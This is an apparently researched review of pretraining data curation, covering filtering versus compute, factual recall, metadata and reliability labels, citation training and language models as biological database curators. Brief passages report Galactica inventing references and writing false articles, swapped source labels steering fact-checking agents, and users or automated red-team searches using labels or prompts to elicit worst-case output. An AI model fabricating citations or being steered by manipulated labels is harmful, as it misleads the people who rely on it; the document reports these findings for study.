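For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues chose 30 sources of text whose owners allow anyone to use it, including research papers, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and computer code. They checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels to transcribe. They were checking copyright, but experts could review sources for accuracy in the same way. Further filtering reduced the collection from 7.6 to 1.8 terabytes.

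The team trained a small model on each large source alone and used the benchmark scores to decide how much of each source to include. They then used research papers and most other smaller sources six times each, but only a quarter of the patents. They trained Comma v0.1-1T, a model with 7 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens of this mixture. The table compares it with models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, chosen without regard to licences.

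| Model | MMLU | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Programming (HumanEval) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 54.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 54.5 |
| MPT | 30.2 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 54.3 |
| LLaMA | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 53.4 |

The averages are nearly equal, but Comma is better at exams and programming and much worse at everyday situations. These models also differ in their training code and age, so a more controlled experiment gives a clearer estimate of how much capability is lost by selecting the text. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. FineWeb, the broad web corpus from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn, averaged 43.7 and the Common Pile mixture 40.8. The two scored about the same on science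 questions and MMLU, but FineWeb led by 8.3 points on HellaSwag and 7.6 on PIQA.

Kandpal and colleagues point to research that links HellaSwag scores to text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages on hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile largely lacks. An expert choosing authoritative sources would probably leave out much of the same material, but a model apparently learns from it what people do when they wash a dog or fix a shelf.

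The licensing rule does not filter text for truth, and the published results measure only skill. TruthfulQA scores would be hard to interpret anyway, because the training text includes a version of the test's questions.

### Why the best filter depends on the computing budget

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer who can afford a long training run has to go through it many times. Each repetition is worth less, because the model has already learned much of what the text contains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, describe the decline with a half-life. If b is the utility of an example when the model first sees it, then its utility after k earlier viewings is:

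b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

Repeating training data reduces its utility, which halves after τ repetitions. The experiments used models that match images to captions, not language models. The filter kept 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks than the one trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million samples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results.

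An invented example shows how this works for text. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens from the web. A strict filter keeps the best 1 trillion, and a loose one keeps the best 3 trillion. On the first training pass, a trillion tokens are worth 1 unit if strictly filtered, 0.7 if loosely filtered and 0.4 if unfiltered. Each further pass over the same text is worth 80% of the pass before it.

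| Tokens in the training run | Strict filter | Loose filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 trillion | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10 trillion | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 trillion | 4.9 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| 40 trillion | 5.0 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

The strict filter is best for short runs, the loose one for medium runs, and no filter for the longest. The strictly filtered text can never provide more than 5 units of total value, however long the developer trains on it.

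Repetition is only part of the explanation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports the same shift in models that read every document only once. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best for small computing budgets, but lighter filters did better as budgets grew. The shift was much slower when the researchers trained a model of fixed size for longer, which suggests that larger models learn more from messy text than smaller ones do.

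A better training method can delay the point at which a strict filter stops helping. Fang and colleagues trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline and scored them on 22 tasks. The score was 0.550 with one pass over fresh text and 0.489 with ten passes over a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. This was higher than the score from a single pass over the RefinedWeb text, which is ten times larger and less strictly filtered.

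Comma's results are less tidy. To train a version on two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues repeated their data mixture, so some sources appeared up to 16 times. The model's average score rose from 54.7 to 57.4 and its MMLU score from 42.4 to 49.8, but its score on the harder ARC questions fell from 52.8 to 45.8. The team expects a mixture designed for the longer run to do better.

Mohri and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion, that with enough computing power "the best data filter is no data filter". They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied the five filters in the first table, and trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, always did better on text from most of the filters than on unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on text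 from any of the five filters. Large models even benefited when the researchers added web pages with the words in random order, perhaps because a shuffled page about France still mentions Paris.

Fang and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they compared the filters at a fixed training length, while Mohri and colleagues looked for the best result at any length. Fang and colleagues also expected that a developer with far more computing power than data would do better to repeat the looser corpus a few times than the strict one many times.

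The no-filter result has limited practical importance for now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of Common Crawl would overtake training on RefinedWeb only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs. That estimate extrapolates from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one of 240 trillion. They also judged models mainly by how well the models predicted three collections of text, a measure that, like the pretraining penalty, does not depend on whether the text is true.

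### Recall of facts

Microsoft's phi models are the usual example of the drawbacks of selective training. Microsoft trained them on strictly filtered web text and textbook-like material written by other models. The 14-billion-parameter phi-4, released in December 2024, scored about 85% on MMLU and 80% on a test of competition mathematics, but only 3% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 39% on SimpleQA.

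Phi-4's 3% score on SimpleQA is a misleading measure of what filtering did. After pretraining, Microsoft trained the model to decline questions it could not answer, and it declined about 81% of those in SimpleQA. Before that step, it answered about 7% correctly and 90% incorrectly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of the same size, trained on a broader corpus, scored about 5%. Phi-4's poor recall therefore seems to come mostly from its size, and the later training made it far more truthful while lowering its accuracy score.

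SimpleQA's obscure questions also make it hard for small models. Its developers chose them because models already scored near the maximum on older question sets, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). In *AFCS* (2026), a base model with 7 billion parameters answered 3.6% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and one with 32 billion answered 5.9%.

Choosing text that is dense in facts can make up for a model's smaller size. *AFCS* trained the smaller model on another 20 billion tokens, which software had rewritten around individual facts. The model's score rose to 5.6% on SimpleQA and from 23.1% to 29.8% on PopQA, where the 32-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% without the rewritten text. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) continued training a model on a trillion tokens derived from Wikipedia, alongside ordinary pretraining text. The model's SimpleQA score rose from 7.2%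 to 23.5%, higher than that of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

*LMEnt* (2025) comes closer to testing a curated source without rewriting. It trained small models only on Wikipedia. With about a hundredth of the computing, a 600-million-parameter model beat the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and an intermediate version of OLMo-1B on PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. But the comparison favours Wikipedia, because PopQA questions are about things that Wikipedia covers, while the other models were also trained on code, mathematics and general web pages. The result shows that a developer who knows what users will ask can improve recall with little computing by choosing text on those subjects.

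Recall scores depend heavily on how researchers measure them, as results from the newer OLMo 3 models, which have open training data, show. *WRAP++* (2026) reports that the versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters answered 34.8% and 42.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one of 128 attempts. A user who asks once would get the right answer much less often, and 128 guesses at a year or a surname will sometimes include the right one by luck. Still, the scores suggest that models store many facts that they rarely give as their first answer.

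Pretraining corpora already contain much of the text a model needs to answer factual questions. According to *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), most SimpleQA questions can be answered from Wikipedia and a set of linked pages, yet pretraining leaves much of that knowledge unused. When a model could search these sources while answering, adding ordinary web text from DCLM to the search collection changed accuracy very little, so the extra pages did not stop the model from using the good ones. For factual recall, deleting weaker pages may matter less than making sure the model learns from the strong ones.

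### The closest tests of truthfulness

No one appears to have filtered a pretraining corpus for factual accuracy, trained a model on the result, and published a comparison of its truthfulness with that of a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. A few studies cover parts of the question.

Meta's Galactica (2022) is the best-known attempt to train a large model on curated knowledge. It had 120 billion parameters and was trained on about four passes through a corpus of 106 billion tokens. The corpus was mainly scientific papers, reference works and encyclopedias, and it included reviewed protein entries from Swiss-Prot. Galactica did well on scientific benchmarks for its time. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA it got about 26% right, compared with 21% for OPT, a larger Meta model trained on general text. Galactica's developers noted that its score was still low and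 concluded that poor data could not be the only cause.

Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online in November 2022 and withdrew it after three days. Users had shown that it would write fluent, authoritative-sounding articles on false premises and invent references, sometimes attributing them to real scientists. Galactica had learned the form of a scientific paper from accurate examples, but it could use that form for false content. Further training after pretraining might have prevented some of this, but Galactica had received little of it, so the episode is weak evidence about what a curated corpus could do in a modern chatbot.

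Varshney and colleagues tested the closest thing to an accuracy filter, a label for "technical correctness" that covers both factual and syntactic correctness. A language model labelled pages without looking anything up, and smaller models were trained to reproduce its labels. Training on text labelled "highly correct" generally gave better results than training on unfiltered text, especially in programming. Filtering by other attributes helped more, so the researchers left correctness out of their combined filters.

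This result is encouraging but narrow. A syntax error is easy to recognise by reading the page, but a wrong date or a misattributed discovery usually isn't. The benchmarks also measure only skill, and pages that teach a procedure helped more than purely factual ones. A developer who chose filters by these benchmarks would therefore tend to remove the factual pages a model needs to recall facts.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured how often models hallucinated after researchers removed incorrect claims from the data used for fine-tuning, a short period of training after pretraining. It compared documents written by people with documents written by the model. Models often became more accurate after training on their own documents, with the claims they judged doubtful removed, than after training on accurate documents written by people. A likely reason is that true but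 unfamiliar claims teach a model to state things it doesn't know. The result may not carry over to pretraining, where everything starts out unfamiliar, but it shows that removing false text does not always reduce false answers the most.

The amount of false text in the training data limits how much an accuracy filter can help. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and asked GPT-5-mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question.

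| Subject | Support the answer | Contradict it | Contradicting share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 0% |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 6% |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 8% |

On these subjects the correct answer easily outnumbers the alternatives, which helps explain why large models tolerate unfiltered text. But exam questions tend to have well-documented answers, and the search relied on keywords and one model's judgement. The balance could be very different for a popular misconception or an obscure claim with a single source. Mohri and colleagues describe their study as initial.

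### Protein models and biological databases

Work on protein language models also tests whether a carefully selected dataset can replace a larger one. These models learn from amino acid sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The training program hides some of the amino acids and the model predicts them. Researchers then use the model's internal representations to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

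The best-known family of protein language models, Meta's ESM-2, has up to 15 billion parameters. In *Protein Language Models: Is Scaling Necessary?* (2024), Fournier and colleagues presented AMPLIFY, whose larger version has only 350 million. They argued that protein databases are a biased sample of natural proteins, and that better data and design could improve models more than increasing their size. AMPLIFY was competitive with much larger ESM-2 models at a small fraction of the cost.

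AMPLIFY's results are hard to attribute to curation because Fournier and colleagues also changed the model's architecture and training code. *recAMPLIFY* (2026) explains that differences in size and data make direct comparison with ESM-2 unreliable. The two model families drew on different releases of the same sequence collection. ESM-2's developers sampled evenly across groups of related proteins, whereas AMPLIFY's kept more of the near-copies, so AMPLIFY, supposedly the better-curated model, had less strictly deduplicated data. ESM-2's pretraining code is also unpublished, which makes it hard to rerun on AMPLIFY's sequences.

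AMPLIFY's successor, *recAMPLIFY*, weakens the case for curation a little further. It passes data through some of its layers repeatedly, and with 155 million parameters it stays competitive with the 350-million-parameter AMPLIFY after training on the same two trillion tokens. The new design cut the model's size by more than half without changing the data. Chance may also have affected AMPLIFY's results, since *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) points out that its developers trained each model only once. But the same paper cites evidence that highly redundant sequences can harm a model and that careful selection can help.

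Even a clean result would apply only to sequences, not to annotations. AMPLIFY's training data contains no statements about what proteins do, so the misannotation that Schnoes and colleagues measured cannot affect it. The data is wrong only if a sequence does not correspond to a real protein, as with the fragments of sheep DNA listed as bacterial proteins.

*TheBioCollection* (2026) turns annotations into training text. It combines databases of small molecules, proteins, genomes, cells and biochemical pathways into a corpus of 52.6 billion tokens, and adds properties that software calculated for each record. Its developers trained a 16-billion-parameter model on the corpus. The model's overall score on their own set of biological tasks more than doubled, with gains in every area, and its general language ability stayed nearly the same.

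A specialist corpus can therefore add skill without much weakening a model's other abilities, provided the model also learns from general text. But the developers designed the test to match the corpus, and they compared training on the databases with not training on them. To isolate the effect of curation, researchers could instead train one copy of a model on Swiss-Prot's reviewed annotations and another on the same number of unreviewed TrEMBL annotations, matched by protein family. They could then ask both models about proteins whose functions laboratories have only just established, and count wrong answers separately from refusals.

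## Labelling sources by reliability instead of deleting them

When Swiss-Prot's curators came to doubt that SIRT5 removes acetyl groups in living organisms, they kept the statement and added a warning. Protein databases also keep annotations assigned by software, with an evidence code showing that nobody checked them. Biologists who need certainty can skip these annotations, while others can still use them as leads. A developer could likewise keep a doubtful web page in the pretraining data and put a label in front of it. This might preserve rare facts and everyday knowledge that strict filtering can lose, but only if the model learns to treat text differently depending on its label.

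### Putting the site's name before each page

Training a model with a label before each document is known as metadata conditioning. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, present a simple version called MeCo, which has two phases:

1. For the first 90% of training, the program puts the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The penalty counts only the document's own tokens, so the model reads the name but does not learn to predict it.
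2. For the last 10%, the documents have no label, so the model learns to work without one.

The unlabelled phase is necessary. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with labels throughout averaged only 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 after ordinary pretraining. MeCo, which uses both phases, averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens, a third fewer than the 240 billion that ordinary pretraining needed to reach the same score. The labels take no extra work to produce, because web corpora usually record each page's address.

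MeCo raised the score on TruthfulQA, one of the ten benchmarks, from 35.2 to 38.5. This is weak evidence of greater truthfulness because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, the difference is about 27 of the 817 questions, and the model given a longer run of ordinary pretraining scored 37.8.

After training, a user can steer the model by putting a site's name before a question. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the MeCo model scored 54.7 with no name, 60.9 with the name of the trivia site factmonster.com, and 53.6 with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Even invented names, such as factquizmaster.com, raised the model's average across the ten benchmarks by half a point, but they made almost no difference to a model trained without labels.

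When Gao and colleagues replaced every site's name in MeCo with a random string, the benchmark average was still 56.7, so the model apparently needs to know only which pages belong together. It may learn from the pages themselves that some groups are more useful, or the grouping may simply help it organise what it learns, without any judgement of quality. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, so they don't establish that MeCo works because the model learns which sites to trust.

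A label also can't correct a common falsehood if it is missing when the user asks the question. In the tower example, suppose the 40 correct pages come from an encyclopedia and the 60 pages that copied one wrong height come from a forum. An ideal model trained with labels learns to predict the right height after an encyclopedia label and the wrong one after a forum label. If the question has no label, and the model expects the two kinds of page in the same proportions as in training, it averages over them:

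P(right) = P(encyclopedia) × P(right | encyclopedia) + P(forum) × P(right | forum) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

Training without labels would give the same 40%. To get the benefit of labels, the developer has to add the encyclopedia label to users' questions or train the model afterwards to answer as if the label were there.

### Which labels help

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label in 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. A model given full web addresses as labels needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining. Labels for topic or educational quality didn't speed up training. The researchers could not reproduce the gain from MeCo's two-phase method, possibly because their data, models and test software differed.

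The gain from web addresses also depended on the prompt. When five worked examples came before each question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. With the question alone, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) later tested more detailed labels with the same set-up. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks.

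| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Site name only | 47.2 |
| Quality score from 25 to 50 | 47.3 |
| Quality score of 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, described freely by a language model | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from 576 fixed combinations | 46.7 |
| Five new tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |

The researchers conclude that labels must be fine-grained to help, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 576 fixed combinations didn't help, while a quality score with 26 levels did. The differences are also small, all one point or less. Combining the full address with the detailed quality score gave no further improvement.

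The meaningless tokens were the same for every document, so they carried no information about any of them, yet the model learned to use them differently for good and bad text. A model can evidently pick up some signs of quality without quality labels. But none of these labels, including the quality score, indicates whether a page is true.

An experiment with artificial languages helps explain why prompt length matters. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars. Five labels, each with two possible values, identified the grammar. Some models saw labels on half their training strings and others saw none. The researchers then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether the model could finish it grammatically.

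Models trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time when given the first five symbols, while models trained with all five labels never succeeded. When given 25 symbols, the two groups succeeded 82% and 83% of the time respectively, and models trained with three of the five labels succeeded 88% of the time. The labels had let models identify the grammar without using the text, so these models were worse at recognising it from a short sample. Factual questions to a chatbot are often a single line. If the same effect occurs in ordinary language, training with labels could make a model worse at judging what kind of answer such a question needs, unless the developer supplies the label or enough other context.

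### Low-value text and stored facts

The most striking result in favour of labels comes from models trained on invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a model can store, in bits. A birth date chosen at random from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits. Their models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only about one when each fact appeared 100 times.

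The researchers then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The junk came from a pool of biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom the model never saw. In some runs, a special token marked the start of every useful biography. The table compares how much the models stored about the people in the useful biographies.

| Training text | Times each useful fact appeared | Capacity compared with no junk |
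|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 100% |
| With junk | 100 | 5% |
| With junk | 300 | 33% |
| With junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 50% |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 300 | 100% |
| With highly repetitive junk | 100 | 100% |

Junk data cut the amount of knowledge the model stored to a twentieth of what it stored without junk, and adding a single label before the useful text brought it back to half. The label had no preset meaning, so the model had to learn during training that the facts after it recur and are worth storing.

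However, the junk consisted of facts that appeared too rarely for the model to learn, like serial numbers on a shopping site, rather than falsehoods. The experiment therefore shows that labels can protect a model's memory from clutter, but not that they can protect it from errors. Repetitive junk, which covered only 1,000 people, did not harm memory at all, whereas repeated falsehoods are the ones most likely to become a model's answers.

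Deleting the junk would also have worked better than labelling it. To match the model trained on useful text alone, the model trained on labelled data needed three times as many exposures to each useful fact. Each exposure took eight times as many tokens because of the junk, so training used 24 times as many tokens overall. A developer who can identify worthless text should remove it. Labels make more sense for text that is poor in one respect and valuable in another, such as a forum with inaccurate history but useful instructions for fixing a bicycle.

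Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that adding domain names to ordinary web pages would have the same effect as their special token. MeCo and its successors tested this idea on real text and found much smaller gains. These studies measured benchmark scores rather than counting stored facts, so the results are not directly comparable. There was also less junk to label, because filters had already removed most of it from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, the datasets they used.

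### Marking good and bad sentences

Conditional training uses labels that rate the text itself, whereas the labels described so far identify its source or topic. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity (rude or offensive language). They put a "good" marker before sentences that passed and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained a model with 124 million parameters on all of them. When they generated text with the model, they started each text with the "good" marker.

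The average toxicity of the model's writing fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from zero to one. Marking each sentence worked substantially better than marking whole documents. The researchers also tried conditional training on two other problems, leaks of personal information and badly formatted code, and compared it with filtering, which deletes the worst documents. Filtering reduced unwanted output well on all three problems. But for personal information and code, filtering made the model's output differ more from a much more capable model's output than any other method did, which the researchers took as a sign of lost capability. Conditional training generally kept more capability, although filtering did better on one test of working code.

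Using the markers from the start also worked better than adding them later. For personal information, the model's score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway through. This fits the experiments on false capitals, in which later correction only partly worked.

Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the content that developers want models to avoid, but their experiments did not cover falsehoods. A wrong date would be much harder for a classifier to recognise than an insult.

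### Learning which source to trust

A model might not need such a verdict if it can compare a source's claims with the rest of its training text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings. They trained the model on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on separate questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, the reliable tag if it agreed with the answers and the unreliable tag if it did not. In the second stage, they trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but without questions or answers that could confirm them.

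Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. It had learned to absorb more from a source whose earlier statements had been useful. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It grew when the tags predicted reliability more accurately and was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

One result doesn't fit. When the researchers asked the model directly whom a string referred to, it did best on definitions with a third tag it had never seen, better even than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one.

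Reliability here means agreement with other training text, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, so a site that corrects a common misconception could look unreliable. An expert rating the site could in principle avoid this mistake by checking it against evidence outside the corpus.

### Citing the document a fact came from

Source-aware training tries to teach a language model to cite the documents it learned from, much as a database entry links statements to sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people a short identifier. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the documents and identifiers together, then used questions about half the documents to teach it to cite an identifier after each answer. They tested it on questions about the other half.

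The model cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole text and not to each fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, up from 80.9% without identifiers, and its first choice of citation was right for 47.3% of its correct answers. But repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer, and the model also needed to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time.

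Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used real text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and scientific papers, with document titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each document taught the model to cite passages it had memorised word for word, but not facts it had to rephrase or combine. The researchers therefore had another model write questions and answers that restated each document's facts together with its title. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Citations were still improving when the added text was 16 times as long as the original.

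Such a citation is useful even if the source is wrong, because a user can look it up and a developer can find the page that needs correcting. It doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that page, since other pages may say the same thing. The method also requires too many resources to be practical for a whole corpus. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying it only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia.

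### Wrong, ignored and misused labels

A wrong reliability label can do harm. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) tested five models that check claims against evidence from sources labelled as high or low reliability. When the researchers swapped the labels but left the evidence unchanged, the models' confidence and their decisions about whether to keep searching followed the labels in 49 of 50 comparisons. Anyone who can change a label can therefore change a model's confidence in the evidence.

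The ratings are also open to dispute. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models trained on images and text already associate news outlets with different levels of credibility. The researchers judged those associations against ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which they describe as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A developer who labelled a corpus with such ratings would build the same limits into the model.

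Even a correct label helps only if the model gives it the right weight. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a predictor's answer and a statement of how often the predictor was right. If it is right a share r of the time and its errors fall evenly on the other options, Bayes' rule says that its answer should multiply the odds of that option by:

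3r / (1 − r)

The result is one at 25% accuracy, so the predictor's answer should change nothing, and zero at 0%, so the model should rule that answer out. Both models still shifted substantially towards the predictor's answer at 25% and even at 0%. These labels appeared in the prompt, and training with reliability labels might teach a model to use them better.

People have a similar problem with evidence codes. Pop and colleagues write that many users of biological databases ignore or misunderstand information about where annotations came from, particularly in large computational analyses. They add that what submitters report about their data is hard to verify. Training can make a model respond to labels more consistently than a hurried biologist does, but it can't correct wrong labels.

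Keeping bad text also teaches the model to write it. A user who knows the labels can use them to request the worst material, as the drop in accuracy after the 4chan label shows. In Korbak and colleagues' tests, a program that searched for prompts that produce unwanted text kept finding more effective ones, even against models trained with the markers. Filtering leaves less of this material in the model for a user to elicit.

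The hardest problem is that one source can be right about some things and wrong about others. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), Ashkinaze and colleagues, who built a test called Learn2Discern from real news outlets, identify this as a core limitation of giving each source a single rating. Labelling a newspaper by its site name gives its football results and its horoscopes the same label. Even a single paper can need two labels. For example, a 2009 paper correctly reported that SIRT5 activates CPS1 but gave the wrong reason.

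UniProt avoids this problem by attaching evidence codes to individual statements. Korbak and colleagues marked individual sentences and showed that a model can learn from labels that fine. But having experts label every claim in a corpus would cost at least as much as curating all of it by hand. Only software could produce labels on that scale, and it would have to judge whether each claim is true.

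## Using language models as curators

Language models are the obvious candidates for judging claims across a whole corpus, because they process text quickly and their training covers almost every subject to some extent. Biologists have already tried them on a smaller version of the job, filling in database entries from papers, where researchers can compare the models' entries with an expert's.

### Software that reads papers

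The NIH administrators who worried about the cost of curation in 2015 suggested that software might extract facts from papers instead. Karp (2016) replied in *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?* that the programs of the time made far too many mistakes. In two sets of results, average error rates were 18% and 24% for programs that only had to find the names of things such as genes, diseases and chemicals, and 45% and 57% for programs that had to extract a relationship, such as a chemical causing a disease. The curators of EcoCyc and the Candida Genome Database had error rates under 2%.

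That comparison favored the curators, because the programs' error rates included facts they had missed, while the check on the curators counted only false statements. Karp's other objections were stronger. Each program extracted one narrow kind of fact, whereas EcoCyc had 360 fields to fill, and no program could settle a disagreement between papers. The programs might also save little time. EcoCyc's curators spent four hours a month on triage, or 0.83% of their time. If a programmer needed a month to install a triage program, it would take about three years to make up for that month of work.

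Language models can extract many more kinds of fact than those programs could. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues, 2026) reviews how databases now use these models. Triage suits automation because a curator can quickly discard an irrelevant paper, and other searches can find a missed one. The table gives results for harder tasks. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, recall is the share of correct items that were extracted, and F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low.

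| Task | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise gene names | GNorm2 | F1 of 0.89 |
| Extract chemical reactions from abstracts | Models trained on EnzChemRED | F1 of 0.84 |
| Extract the substances an enzyme acts on | FuncFetch, using GPT-4 | Precision 0.86, recall 0.64 |
| Choose Gene Ontology terms for microRNAs | GOFlowLLM | Curators agreed with 86.7% |

*GOFlowLLM* follows the flowcharts that curators use to annotate microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. It processed 6,996 papers in under 57 hours and proposed 1,826 annotations. Curators checked a sample, and if that sample is typical, they would reject the chosen term in about 240 proposals. Checking took roughly 80% less time than ordinary curation because curators could usually judge a proposal from the passage the model had quoted. But a curator who reads only that passage will miss any contradictory result elsewhere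 in the paper.

Wood and colleagues know of no major curated database that adds AI-extracted facts without a person checking them. Mistakes would do a lot of harm, because more than a billion annotations depend on 1.2 million others that are based on experiments. Expert checking has become the main cost of developing AI extraction systems, and the world has only about 100 to 200 full-time professional curators.

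### Tests with models from 2026

Newer models do not always make better curators. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on more than 9,000 experiments that curators had already annotated. The model identified the mouse strain correctly in 77% of the relevant experiments and the cell line in 59%. The best 2026 models were not significantly better statistically. Many errors came from typing mistakes and inconsistent names in the original records, which a more capable model can't always resolve. GPT-4o's annotations also revealed mistakes by the curators in over 200 experiments, about 2% of the total.

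On another task, translating written descriptions of anatomy into standard terms, new models have clearly overtaken older software. In *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes*, Balhoff and Lapp (2026) tested five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model received the source paper, the guide that human curators had used, four vocabularies and a program to check its output. The models agreed with a reference set of annotations much better than an earlier specialist program did, on all four measures.

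For language models, finding the right papers is harder than reading them. *FlyAOC* (2026), a test based on a fruit-fly database, requires a model to search for papers before it annotates them, so a failed search leads to a missing annotation. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) found in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* that most leading models extract data well from papers they are given, though they can struggle with context. When the models had to find the literature themselves, they missed references or invented them. *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's newest tools for scientists, including one that verifies citations.

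### What experts found in 453 enzyme predictions

A program can pass the usual tests and still fill a database with errors. In 2023 researchers published DeepECTransformer, a model that predicts an enzyme's official number from its amino acid sequence. They applied it to *E. coli* proteins with no known function, tested three of the predictions in a laboratory and reported that all three were right. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues then reviewed all 453 predictions by hand in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (2025).

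| Experts' verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 | 30% |
| Less precise than UniProt's annotation | 27 | 6% |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Contradicted by existing evidence | 245 | 54% |

Simple checks caught most of the problems. Looking up each protein in UniProt showed that 121 already had the predicted number. Of those, 87% were in the UniProt version used to build the model's training data, so many of the model's apparent discoveries were already in the data it was trained on.

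Knowledge of the organism ruled out other predictions. The model predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. It also predicted that another protein, YrhB, carries out a reaction already assigned to the enzyme QueD. Bacteria without a working QueD can't carry out that reaction, so YrhB evidently does not perform it.

Counting repeated labels revealed another 126 errors. For example, the model had labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none resembles that family and experiments had already established other functions for eight. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to labels that are common in its training data when the sequence provides little information.

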